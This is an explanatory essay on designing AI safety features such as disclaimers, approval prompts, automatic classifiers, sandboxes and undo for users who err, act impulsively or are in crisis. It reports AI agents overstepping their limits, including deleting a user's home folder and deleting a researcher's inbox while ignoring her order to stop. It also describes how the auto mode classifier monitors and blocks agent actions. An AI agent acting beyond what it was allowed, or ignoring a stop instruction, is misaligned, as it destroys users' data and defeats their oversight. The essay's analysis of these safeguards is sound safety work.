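# Designing AI safety features for users who err, act impulsively or are in crisis

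## The careful user that safety features assume, and the users they meet

AI products have safety features such as warnings, requests for confirmation, refusals, time limits and links to crisis lines. Many of these work only if the user reads the warning, checks the answer, thinks about what will follow from a click, or notices that they need help and asks for it. Design for users who err, act impulsively or are in crisis looks for features that still protect people who do none of these things. It draws on the safety engineering of machines and medical devices, behavioural economics and psychiatry. Its main subject today is the chatbot, a program that converses in ordinary language and increasingly also acts on the user's behalf.

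A user might tell a chatbot with access to their email and photos to delete everything from Sam, forgetting that their address book holds two Sams. The chatbot could be designed to show a disclaimer that deletion is permanent and that it can make mistakes, then delete everything after one click. Or it could move everything to a hidden bin, keep it there for thirty days and restore it on request. The disclaimer is enough for a user who reads it, remembers the second Sam and stops, but the bin also protects a user who clicks without reading.

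A bin that keeps deleted messages for thirty days can also endanger someone who shares an account with an abusive partner and may need those messages gone at once. Most disputes about protective features involve this kind of tradeoff between helping people who err and harming people who knew what they were doing.

### The fully rational user

A disclaimer needs a reader who is fully rational in the economists' sense. Such a person has stable goals, holds accurate beliefs about how likely each outcome is, revises those beliefs correctly when new evidence arrives, and picks the action with the highest expected utility (the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability). *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (Manski and Sheshinski, 2023) uses "complete rationality" in much this sense. Hardly anyone thinks this describes real people. Herbert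 Simon, whose 1955 article began the modern study of bounded rationality, thought human reasoning was at best an "extremely crude and simplified approximation" to the ideal.

The ideal does show what a disclaimer is for. Suppose a user can either accept a chatbot's answer or check it. Checking costs one unit of effort, and an error that slips through costs fifty. A rational user then checks whenever the chance of error exceeds a threshold, which Manski and Sheshinski derive for doctors choosing between watching a patient and treating aggressively:

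p* = (loss from acting when nothing is wrong) / (that loss + gain from acting when something is wrong)

Here the loss is 1 and the gain is 49, so p* is 1/50, or 2%. If the chatbot is wrong 3% of the time and the user guesses 1%, the user skips a check worth making. A user who guesses 40% is much less accurate but still rightly checks. The decision depends only on which side of 2% the guess falls, so the disclaimer has to move the guess across that threshold. A disclaimer can therefore work on people whose guesses are quite inaccurate, but not on people who never read it or don't connect it with the answer on the screen, and warnings often fail in these ways.

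### Slips, impulses, confusion and crisis

A use error is an action, or a failure to act, that leads to a result neither the user nor the designer intended. The US FDA's guidance for manufacturers, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), adds that a device failure must not be the only cause and that the error must have led, or could have led, to harm. Psychologists divide such errors into slips and mistakes. In a slip, the user has the right intention but carries it out wrongly, for example by typing the name of the wrong Sam in their contacts. In a mistake, the plan itself is wrong, as when someone deletes messages because they believe the phone keeps its own copy.

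An impulsive act follows a momentary urge that the same person would reject after a delay. For example, a user might delete six years of photographs after an argument on Monday night and want them back on Thursday. Clearer wording would not have helped, because the user read the notice, understood it and meant to delete them. Impulsive acts are also hard to fit into the economists' scheme, because Manski and Sheshinski assume that each person has stable preferences and merely fails to act on them. Calling the deletion impulsive means treating Thursday's preference as the one that counts. That seems fair for photographs, but if someone has finally broken off a bad relationship on Monday, that decision may be sound even if they regret it on Thursday.

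Confusion is a misunderstanding of what the system is or does. A user may think that the chatbot has looked up a fact when it has not, or that a human is reading along. According to the FDA, hazards arise when a device demands more than the user is capable of, works against the user's expectations, or is used in surroundings that impair the user's perception or thinking.

A user in crisis is in acute distress, such as suicidal thinking, psychosis (a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions) or mania (an abnormally heightened, driven mood), with their judgement or safety at immediate risk. They can make slips, act on impulse and be confused all at once. A recycle bin would still undo a rash deletion, but much of the danger now lies in the conversation, where nobody can undo a chatbot's reply that confirms a delusion.

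Designing separately for careful and vulnerable users is mostly a mistake, because anyone can be either at different times. An engineer who checks every command at ten in the morning may approve anything at two at night. The FDA lists "mental and emotional state" among the characteristics that affect whether a person can operate a device, alongside memory, eyesight and literacy. Manski and Sheshinski formalize this idea in a model where people choose what is best for them with probability α, and otherwise make a choice unrelated to what they want. The results are the same whether a fixed share α of the population always chooses well or everyone lapses now and then.

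Some people spend more of their lives at risk than others. *Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards, defines a "vulnerable consumer" as one at greater risk of harm because of age, literacy, physical or mental condition, or lack of access to safety information. A product can also attract people because of the state they are in. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health, as had almost half of the users in severe psychological distress. Diabetes can damage the eyes and nerves that a patient needs to work a diabetes device, so the FDA wants people with such limitations among the test users. A chatbot that people consult because they are distressed will likewise have many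 users whose distress makes it harder to use well.

### Remove the hazard, guard against it, then warn

Safety engineers had to deal with inattentive users long before chatbots, and they rank protections in a settled order. The FDA takes this order from ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, which ranks measures by preference and effectiveness. The best measure is to design the hazard out, for instance with a connector that does not fit the wrong component. Where designers cannot do that, they add protective measures such as guards, interlocks and low-battery alarms. The FDA ranks warnings in the manual and user training last because users have to remember the information or go back to it, the label may not be at hand, and knowledge from training fades. If test users make errors on critical tasks and the manufacturer responds by rewriting the instructions, it has to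 supply new data showing that the rewrite worked.

The agency revised the guidance in August 2026, mostly to bring its terms into line with current standards. The consultancy Emergo by UL found in *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) that the core expectation is still that manufacturers should reduce use-related risk through design as far as possible. The guidance is not binding even on device makers, and a general-purpose chatbot is not usually a medical device, but chatbot designers can still use the guidance as a model.

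In the deletion example, the bin ranks highest because it removes the hazard of permanent loss for a month. Having the chatbot list both Sams and wait for the user to pick one would be a guard. The disclaimer's rank depends on where and when it appears. The FDA counts a warning screen just before a risky step as a protective measure, one rank above a caution in the manual. A notice at the moment of deletion therefore ranks above small print under the chat window, but both work only if the user reads them.

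The order is less clear for conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes measures that fall roughly on all three levels. The company trained its model to recognise distress and reply safely, routes sensitive conversations to safer models, suggests breaks in long sessions, and has widened access to crisis hotlines. Training resembles designing the hazard out, but it only makes a bad reply less likely, whereas a connector of the wrong shape never fits. OpenAI concedes that in rare cases the model may not behave as intended, so a chatbot, unlike a well-shaped connector, also needs guards in case the training fails.

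Engineering rules also require designers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which ISO/IEC define as use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". The definition covers the behaviour of all types of users, including children, elderly people and people with disabilities. Product-liability law has a corresponding term. ISO/IEC note that people in consumer safety increasingly use "reasonably foreseeable use" to mean both intended use and predictable misuse, which leaves designers little room to dismiss an error as the user's own problem.

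There is an outer limit, which device regulators call abnormal use. The Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical-device rules, gives the example of a hospital technician who switches off a respirator's alarms because they are distracting. Its list of abnormal uses from the standard also includes intentional disregard of safety information. Research Collective, a human-factors firm, reports that the August 2026 revision defines abnormal use as a conscious and deliberate violation of normal use that is also beyond any further reasonable control through the user interface. This definition does not cover every chatbot user who clicks past a disclaimer, because someone who clicks without reading has not deliberately violated anything. And if the designers could reasonably have added a bin, the loss was not beyond their control.

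### How many users are in crisis

For the most severe states, OpenAI published estimates in October 2025 of how often signs of three conditions appear among people who use ChatGPT in a given week.

| Sign in a given week | Share of users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

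For suicide, the share of users counts only those whose conversations contain explicit indicators of possible planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The three groups overlap, so adding the rows would count some users more than once. Emotional attachment is not in itself a crisis.

Even a small percentage of ChatGPT's users is a large number of people. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, and the newsletter Platformer put the number with signs of psychosis or mania at 560,000. By the same arithmetic, about 1.2 million showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer products, put weekly users at 1.2 billion in a November 2026 interview that the Chinese technology site IT之家 relayed in *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). If the old rates still held, 1.8 million people a week would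 show signs of suicidal planning or intent and 840,000 would show signs of psychosis or mania. The rates may well not hold, because OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes a user base that is becoming more global and more diverse, and a rate measured in one population does not automatically apply to another.

The estimates are uncertain for other reasons too. OpenAI calls them initial and warns that they may change materially as its methods improve. Because such conversations are rare, its detection system must accept some false positives (safe cases wrongly flagged) to find a useful share of them. The company compares this with testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The system can also miss people, since someone who is planning suicide but does not write about it leaves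 no explicit sign.

A weekly rate is also a poor guide to how many people pass through a crisis in a year. The yearly share of users showing signs of suicidal planning would be 0.15% if they were the same people every week, and almost 8% if they were different people each week. The true share must lie somewhere between, but it can't be determined from the weekly figures. The closer it is to 8%, the less sense it makes for designers to think of users in crisis as a small and separate group.

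### When protection is worth its cost to everyone else

If only a few users in a thousand need a measure, the others have some claim to be left in peace. Colin Camerer and co-authors gave this trade-off a formula in *Regulation for Conservatives* (2003). They called a rule asymmetrically paternalistic if it creates, in words that Manski and Sheshinski quote, "large benefits for those who make errors" and does little or no harm to people who are fully rational. A measure is worthwhile on their test if

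pB − (1 − p)C − I + ΔΠ > 0

Here p is the share of people who would otherwise err, B is the measure's average benefit to those people, and C is its average cost to everyone else. I is the cost of implementing the measure and ΔΠ is the change in firms' profits, both per user.

If p is 0.0015, the weekly share of users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and B is 1,000, the average benefit per user is 0.0015 × 1,000 = 1.5. Ignoring I and ΔΠ, the measure passes only if 0.9985 × C is less than 1.5, so C, the burden on each other user, must be less than about 1.5.

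The units can be anything. If they are minutes of a person's time, the measure may take up to ninety seconds a week from everyone else. The benefit, B, can be only 1,000 minutes even where lives are at stake, because it is an average over everyone in the group, most of whom would have come through the week unharmed without the measure. A feature that saved nineteen years of life for one in every 10,000 users in crisis, for example, would have a B of about 1,000 minutes.

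Protection for users in rare states must therefore either place little burden on everyone else or be well targeted. Suppose a classifier, a model that sorts messages into categories, catches 80% of users in crisis and wrongly flags 1% of the others, and the protective measure applies only to flagged users. The tolerable burden on each user who receives the measure unnecessarily then rises from 1.5 to about 120. But nearly nine in ten flagged users would still not be in crisis, so even a well-targeted measure must do little harm to people who receive it by mistake.

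When an error is common, a safety feature can be justified with much less at stake. If one user in five will delete the wrong thing and an undo button benefits each of them by 10, the button is justified as long as it burdens each of the other users by less than 2.5. That limit is higher than in the crisis example, even though the benefit is a hundred times smaller.

The example left out ΔΠ for simplicity, but this term may decide whether a company adopts a feature. If a product earns more from longer sessions, a feature that shortens them lowers profit, and the formula subtracts the loss. ΔΠ affects the company directly, while B affects it only through its users' welfare, its reputation and its legal risk. The company can therefore reject, on its own calculation, a measure that passes the full test.

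If the people who err are not a fixed group, and every user has some chance of a bad week, then B and C in the formula fall partly on the same person. That person puts up with a small nuisance in ordinary weeks in return for protection in a bad one. This makes the nuisance easier to justify, but only partly, because some users are much more likely to have a bad week than others.

### Designers have limits too

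All of this assumes that somebody knows p, B and C, and Manski and Sheshinski doubt that planners usually do. They accept that people choose badly and that restrictions can help, but they object that economists write as though the planner were the one fully rational party. In their view, the best policy depends on what people want, how often they choose against it and how much they lose when they do, and planners rarely know these things.

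Suppose, as an example built on their model, that 70% of users are better off if a chatbot closes at midnight and the other 30%, perhaps night-shift workers, are better off if it stays open. Each user who ends up with the right setting scores 1, and every other user scores 0. Closing at midnight for everyone gives an average score of 0.7. If users choose for themselves, get it right with probability α and otherwise pick at random, the average is α + 0.5(1 − α), which exceeds 0.7 once α exceeds 0.4. So users who choose at random more than half of the time can still do better than the best single rule.

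A designer seldom knows α and can't work it out from the scores of the blanket rules. Manski and Sheshinski cite an earlier result of Manski's, which shows that if someone knows only that the two rules would score 0.7 and 0.3, free choice could still score anything from 0 to 1. They add that behavioural economists have done far more to document errors than to measure how much harm the errors do. The same gap exists for AI products, where a finding that users skip a warning shows that they err but doesn't give a value for B.

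In practice, designers have to set some default anyway. A chatbot with no rule for midnight stays open at midnight, and a model with no special training for suicidal users still responds to them. Leaving things alone is also a policy, with its own p, B and C. This is a reason not to wait for full knowledge before acting, but it does not show that the protective setting is the right one. The argument is strongest for protective defaults, safe settings that apply unless the user deliberately changes them, because the night-shift worker can switch the midnight closure off. Manski and Sheshinski direct their results at mandates. They say only that the effect of such gentler measures on welfare cannot be judged without the context.

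They also recommend criteria for choosing when the probabilities are unknown. One is minimax regret, which compares each option with the best choice in hindsight and picks the one whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. Because the probability of a use error is so hard to determine, the FDA takes a simpler approach and tells manufacturers to look mainly at how severe the harm could be.

Suppose a designer knows only that p lies between 0.0001 and 0.01, that B is 1,000 and that C is 1. The greatest possible regret per user is 0.9 for adding the measure, if p is 0.0001, and 9 for leaving it out, if p is 0.01. Under minimax regret, the designer should therefore add the measure. If C is 10, the designer should leave it out, because the greatest possible regret is then 9.9 for adding it and 0.1 for leaving it out.

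## Warnings, approval prompts and automatic checks

Warnings depend on users reading them, but people respond less to a message the more often they see it. Psychologists call this habituation, and it happens without any decision to stop paying attention.

A three-week field experiment at a US university measured how much less often people heed a warning after seeing it repeatedly. Each weekday, 102 students picked three unfamiliar apps from an online store, installed them on their own phones and ranked them. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app wanted. The researchers had forbidden four permissions, including deleting the user's photos and charging purchases to the user's credit card, and students had to pass a quiz on these four before starting. At first, students turned down 87% of the apps that asked for a forbidden permission. After three weeks, those who always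 saw the same warning design turned down 55%, while those whose warning kept changing its appearance turned down 76%.

The students knew the rules and had been told they could lose their course credit for breaking them too often. More than a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission, so the students regularly had a reason to keep reading. Most users encounter real danger much less often. The students' response partly recovered after a day's rest, so spacing warnings out helps. Varying their appearance also helps, but neither measure stopped the response from declining.

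Some warnings keep working. Chrome and Firefox recorded what users did after more than 25 million security warnings in 2013. Firefox users went ahead after only 7% of warnings about malicious software. Chrome users went ahead after 70% of warnings about a website's security certificate, which is meant to confirm the site's identity, and they dismissed the most common certificate warning more often and faster than the rarer ones. Many certificate warnings were false alarms, because a carelessly configured site triggers the same message as a fraudulent one. Ignoring a warning that is usually wrong is sensible, but someone who learns to do so will probably also ignore it when it is right. Extra clicks did little to change this, since 84% of the Firefox users who made the first two clicks needed to get past a certificate warning also made the third.

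### Disclaimers and invented citations

The warning under a chat window that AI can make mistakes appears with every answer, right or wrong, so it doesn't help users decide which answers to check. Court filings are the best-documented example of people using AI answers unchecked, because judges and opposing lawyers can look up whether a cited case exists.

The best-known filing is a 2023 brief in *Mata v. Avianca* that was full of cases ChatGPT had made up. A federal judge in Manhattan punished two lawyers for it, as Hicks recounts in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026). Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has since collected court decisions about AI-invented material in a public database. It held an estimated 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and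 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

Charlotin's database lists cases in which AI produced invented material, plus some in which a court dealt with an unconfirmed allegation of AI use. It misses inventions that no court noticed. It can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many people used AI for a filing and checked the result. It also can't show how many invented citations chatbots' disclaimers prevent.

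Most of the cases involve people who represent themselves, and some may not know how to look up a decision. But experts can make these errors too. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and submitted a filing with made-up quotations. The firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. When the lawyer learned of the error, he turned the false quotations into unquoted text but did not correct what the filing said about the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

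The problem now seems to be shrinking. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline, and told Robert that there are not many cases, "all things considered". Chatbots carried disclaimers well before the numbers fell, so disclaimers probably do not explain the decline. Better models reduce the hazard, which helps even users who never check anything.

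Scientific papers have the same problem on a larger scale. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 invented references appeared in 2025 alone. Journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of them.

Software can do much of this checking. The Free Law Project, where Hicks works, builds free tools that compare AI's legal work with real court records. In the earlier example, a check was worth doing only if the chatbot was wrong more than 2% of the time. If software cuts the effort of checking to a twentieth, that threshold falls to 0.1%. A product can also run the check every time, even when the user suspects nothing. But a tool that only confirms that a case exists would have passed the filing in Brinsa's story, which misdescribed real cases. Catching that kind of error still takes a person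 who reads the decision, or software that compares the claim with the decision's text.

### Approving an agent's actions

AI agents can take actions such as editing files, running commands or sending messages, so their mistakes can do damage before anyone reads the result. Many agents therefore show an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow the next action before it runs. This is stronger than a disclaimer because nothing happens until the user agrees, but it still depends on the user's attention. Approval fatigue is the decline in that attention as a person answers many prompts.

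Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a large test of such prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work with Claude Code, its agent for writing software. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic then tested the same commands on its classifier, which decides whether to block an action.

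The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Anthropic's figures on where the two disagreed make it possible to fill in the full comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate did not change with session length. The testers' decline looks like habituation, but Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when each tester saw the command, and people who get through 50 prompts may tend to click faster.

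Fatigue explains only part of the failure, because testers missed 83% of the dangerous commands even early in the session. Some may already have had the habit of clicking through prompts. Others may not have understood the command, or may have assumed that nothing in a test could hurt them. In an earlier laboratory study of browser warnings, 46% of participants said they clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Anthropic's testers also worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk, so developers working on their own projects may catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands.

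Anthropic makes the product and had a commercial reason to show that fewer interruptions are safe. The experiment also did not measure how often the classifier blocks harmless actions. Without that rate, the 89% means little, because a useless classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

Independent research also suggests that people review actions poorly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Even among those who carefully read most or all of the code their agents wrote, the share was 61%. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to report often approving actions without close review than the rest (70% compared with 43%). This gap remained after the study controlled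 for how often and how long people had used agents. The data are self-reports from volunteers, so they are better evidence of habits than of how many dangerous actions get through.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions in one day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of those seven. They did much better than Anthropic's testers, but the actions were described in plain language and more than a third were out of bounds. Some approvals may not have been errors. Almost everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many people might welcome. However, about a third let it permanently delete an old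 work timesheet.

### Asking rarely, and at the right level

People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. Most commands are harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. The high approval rate alone therefore does not prove that people are careless.

A high approval rate does show how inefficient the prompts are. Suppose one prompt in a thousand concerns a dangerous command and each prompt takes eight seconds to answer, about the average when Yan's participants decided on every action. Users would then spend more than two hours answering prompts per dangerous command. If they catch 13.6% of those commands, that comes to about sixteen hours per dangerous command caught.

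Users behave differently when Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39% of plans. A plan describes what the agent will try to achieve, which users can judge because they know what they want, whereas a single command may mean little to them without its context. Part of the difference may be unrelated to safety, since someone can reject a plan because it is clumsy or expensive. Still, the figures suggest that a product should ask users about goals and important choices, but not about routine commands.

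Approving a plan can't replace checks on individual actions. A user may approve a plan to tidy up a project without realising that one step deletes a colleague's work. Microsoft has proposed asking people only about high-impact or uncertain actions, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, suggests that prompts should also show whether the user can undo the action. There is some evidence that it helps to give people something concrete to examine. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of old and new code were less likely to approve destructive commands and several other risky actions.

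Frequent prompts also lead people to turn off protection. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Because many users would otherwise have no check, designers should compare a less tiring check with no check rather than with perfect supervision.

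Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems flagged for review in May and June 2026. A model rated how harmful each session's actions were and how clearly the user had asked for them. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic checks. Unlike the tester study, this comparison uses real work, but users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier projects. The sessions came only from users who had agreed to share data, and flagged sessions are not typical. The comparison supports the claim that automatic checks are no worse in practice, but it can't show how much harm they prevent.

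### How an automatic check replaces the prompt

The automatic check, called auto mode, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several Anthropic plans in August 2026, although users can switch it off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) explains the design. Suppose a programmer asks the agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project used for working on changes.

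1. Claude Code first compares each action with an allowlist of harmless tools. Reading and searching files changes nothing, so the agent can look through the project freely. Users can add rules of their own, but auto mode suspends very broad ones, such as permission to run any Python program, because these would let some of the most damaging commands skip the later checks.

2. The agent can also edit files inside the project folder without a check. Version control, a system that stores earlier versions of a project, lets the programmer inspect the edits and reverse them. Work that the programmer has not yet saved there lacks this protection.

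3. Everything else goes through a fast filter, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. The filter is a language model that gives a single yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. A command to delete branches from a shared server would probably fail at this point.

4. If the filter flags an action, the model takes a slower second look and reasons through the case. It considers what the command would really do and whether the user authorised it. "Clean up old branches" could mean only the copies on the programmer's own computer, and deleting the shared copies could be irreversible, so the classifier should block the command.

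5. The agent receives the block together with the reason, and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get around the restriction. It might delete only the local copies or ask the programmer which branches to remove.

6. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If it is running without a user present, it stops.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, because an agent that mistook a branch for its own could lead the classifier to make the same mistake. As a result, the classifier sometimes lacks context. If the user never named a particular job or file, the classifier can't distinguish a name the agent found in a reliable place from one it made up.

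In March, Anthropic measured two error rates for the classifier by running it on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| Check | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter and second look | 0.4% | 17% |

The second look removes most of the false positives but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

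People misunderstand each other in a similar way when a vague request leaves each side with a different idea of what the other meant. Anthropic says it has not found a change to the classifier's instructions that fixes the problem and does more good than harm. It also concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. The testers' prompts in the August study contained clearly dangerous commands, whereas the 52 real cases depended on what the user had meant, so the study's 89% is not evidence that the problem has gone away.

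Even with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, most blocks may be false alarms, because dangerous actions may be rarer still. If one action in a thousand is dangerous and the March rates apply, 10,000 actions include about ten dangerous ones, of which the classifier blocks eight. It also blocks about forty harmless ones, so five blocks in six are false alarms. If each false alarm produced an approval prompt, users would learn to dismiss the prompts, as Chrome users did with certificate warnings. Sending the block back to the agent avoids this, because the agent does not start ignoring blocks after repeated false alarms. A mistaken block usually leads to just one retry.

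Customers' experience in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) is consistent with this, although Anthropic chose which companies to feature. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included a blocked action. One engineer there said the blocks he saw made sense, but he goes back to approving each action himself when he works on live infrastructure. Switching like this suits careful users, but someone working late and in a hurry is less likely to notice that the task has become risky.

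### Whether to fall back on the user

Auto mode returns control to the user when an agent has repeatedly tried things that look dangerous. This is a strange time to rely on human review, because the testers did it badly. A rough estimate from the table of their decisions is that if testers could have overruled every block by the classifier, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have fallen from 89% to 13%. Only the 137 commands that both the testers and the classifier caught would have stayed blocked.

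That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because someone who has been using auto mode has answered few prompts, and several blocks in a row are a sign that something is wrong. But seeing fewer prompts is not enough to make people careful. In another part of Yan's experiment, a model let eight of the 18 actions run and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the request. Users still approved 46% of those seven. The prompts described each action neutrally, so explaining why the model had stopped it might have helped.

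In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who tires, catching every dangerous action up to a limit and then becoming steadily less reliable. With a limit of 25 reviews, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer checked every action. Only 42% got through when the reviewer checked 64% of actions, even though some dangerous actions then ran without review. The result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and Turan treats it as a reason to study real people. If anything, the simulation overestimates human reviewers, since its fresh reviewer misses nothing, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands from the start.

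Falling back on the user makes more sense as a way to clarify the task than as a safety check, because only the user knows which branches are old. A product could therefore stop the agent after repeated blocks, list what the agent tried to do, and ask the user for a new instruction. If the product went back to prompting for every command, users would have to make the kind of judgement people have proved bad at, and their fatigue would start to build up again.

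For a few actions, Claude Code already gives the user no approve button. Its designers intend the classifier to always block the agent from sending private code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. This protects users who click without reading, but still lets someone with a good reason proceed.

### Sandboxes, narrow permissions and undo

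Since both people and classifiers miss dangerous actions, designers also need to limit the damage. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. In one incident, an agent tried to delete a file named with a tilde (~). In shell commands, a tilde also stands for the user's home folder, which typically holds their documents, photographs and settings. The agent didn't mark the tilde as a file name, so the command deleted the home folder.

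An approval prompt would have been a weak defence, because the user would have needed to notice missing punctuation in a command that seemed to do what the task required. Blocking the usual delete command would not have been reliable either. Zhong and colleagues point out that there are many ways to delete a file, and that a filter can't reliably predict what a command will do from its text.

A sandbox, which confines a program to certain files and connections, works regardless of how the agent phrases a command. A sandbox that allowed changes only inside the project folder would have saved the rest of the home folder. But sandboxes can also block legitimate work, such as running tests or installing software, and many products then offer to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox. Repeated offers push users to turn the sandbox off, so the protection ends up depending on the user's attention,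 which it was designed not to need. A sandbox also can't protect the files it lets the program change, which are often the ones the user cares about most.

Narrow permissions reduce the danger inside the boundary. An agent that sorts email can be allowed to read and label messages but not delete them. Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from her real inbox and carried on when she told it to stop. If the email system had refused the agent's delete commands, it could not have deleted her messages, even if it ignored her instructions and she was too slow to intervene.

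Leaving users to write these limits themselves does not seem to work well. In the last part of Yan's experiment, 35 participants set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, and when the assistant later asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the request. Overall, the share of overreach they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among participants who had decided on every action without setting rules. Yan extended recruitment for this group after the initial random assignment, which weakens the comparison. Still, the result gives designers a reason to make narrow permissions the default and let careful users widen them.

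Backups and undo can limit the damage even after every earlier measure has failed. A recent backup would have restored the home folder, as long as the agent could not delete the backup too. Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether people recovered their data, 40% involved a permanent loss, 31% an easy recovery and 29% a recovery that took substantial effort. People are more likely to post about a permanent loss than about a file they quickly restored, so permanent losses probably make up a smaller share of all such errors. Still, the reports show that many people give agents access to data they have no other copy of.

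Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that supplies the copy automatically. It holds an agent's changes in a temporary area and leaves the original files untouched until the user accepts the changes. It also records snapshots, so the agent can check what each command did and reverse it. In eleven test tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents detected and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, agents treated the changes as part of the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it and needed less input from the user.

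The user still has to accept the changes at the end and may do so without looking. Reviewing the finished result once is easier than judging a hundred commands, because a missing photo folder is easier to notice than a missing quotation mark in a command. It is still safer to keep the originals for some time after the user accepts, as a thirty-day bin does, so that the user can undo an error they notice the following week.

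Some actions can't be undone. Of the reports in which agents caused harm or someone demonstrated how they could, 17% concerned leaked secrets, which can't be made secret again once someone has seen them. Messages can't be taken back once the recipient has read them, and one user in Vorwerck's account has configured auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. This matters more as automatic checks spread beyond programming, where users usually have version control, to tasks such as answering email. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on individual and team plans, although its published safety data are specific to Claude Code.

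## Delays, limits and other friction against impulsive acts

A designer can slow down an act even when nobody can undo it. Friction is any step, delay or limit deliberately added to make an act slower or harder. An approval prompt is a form of friction, but it doesn't help a user who clicks without thinking. A delay can protect even a user who reads nothing, as long as they change their mind by the time it ends.

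### Present bias

Economists explain many impulsive choices by present bias, a tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens right now. *Present Bias* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2015) sets out the usual model, in which a person counts an immediate benefit or burden at full value and multiplies the value of one that comes x periods later by β × δ^x. The factor δ represents ordinary patience and is so close to 1 over a few days that the examples below mostly ignore it. The factor β discounts everything that is not immediate by the same proportion, and someone with β = 1 has no present bias.

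Suppose an act brings a gain of 6 at once and a cost of 10 later.

| | Gain now, cost later | Gain and cost both later |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 6 against 5: acts | 3 against 5: declines |
| β = 1 | 6 against 10: declines | 6 against 10: declines |

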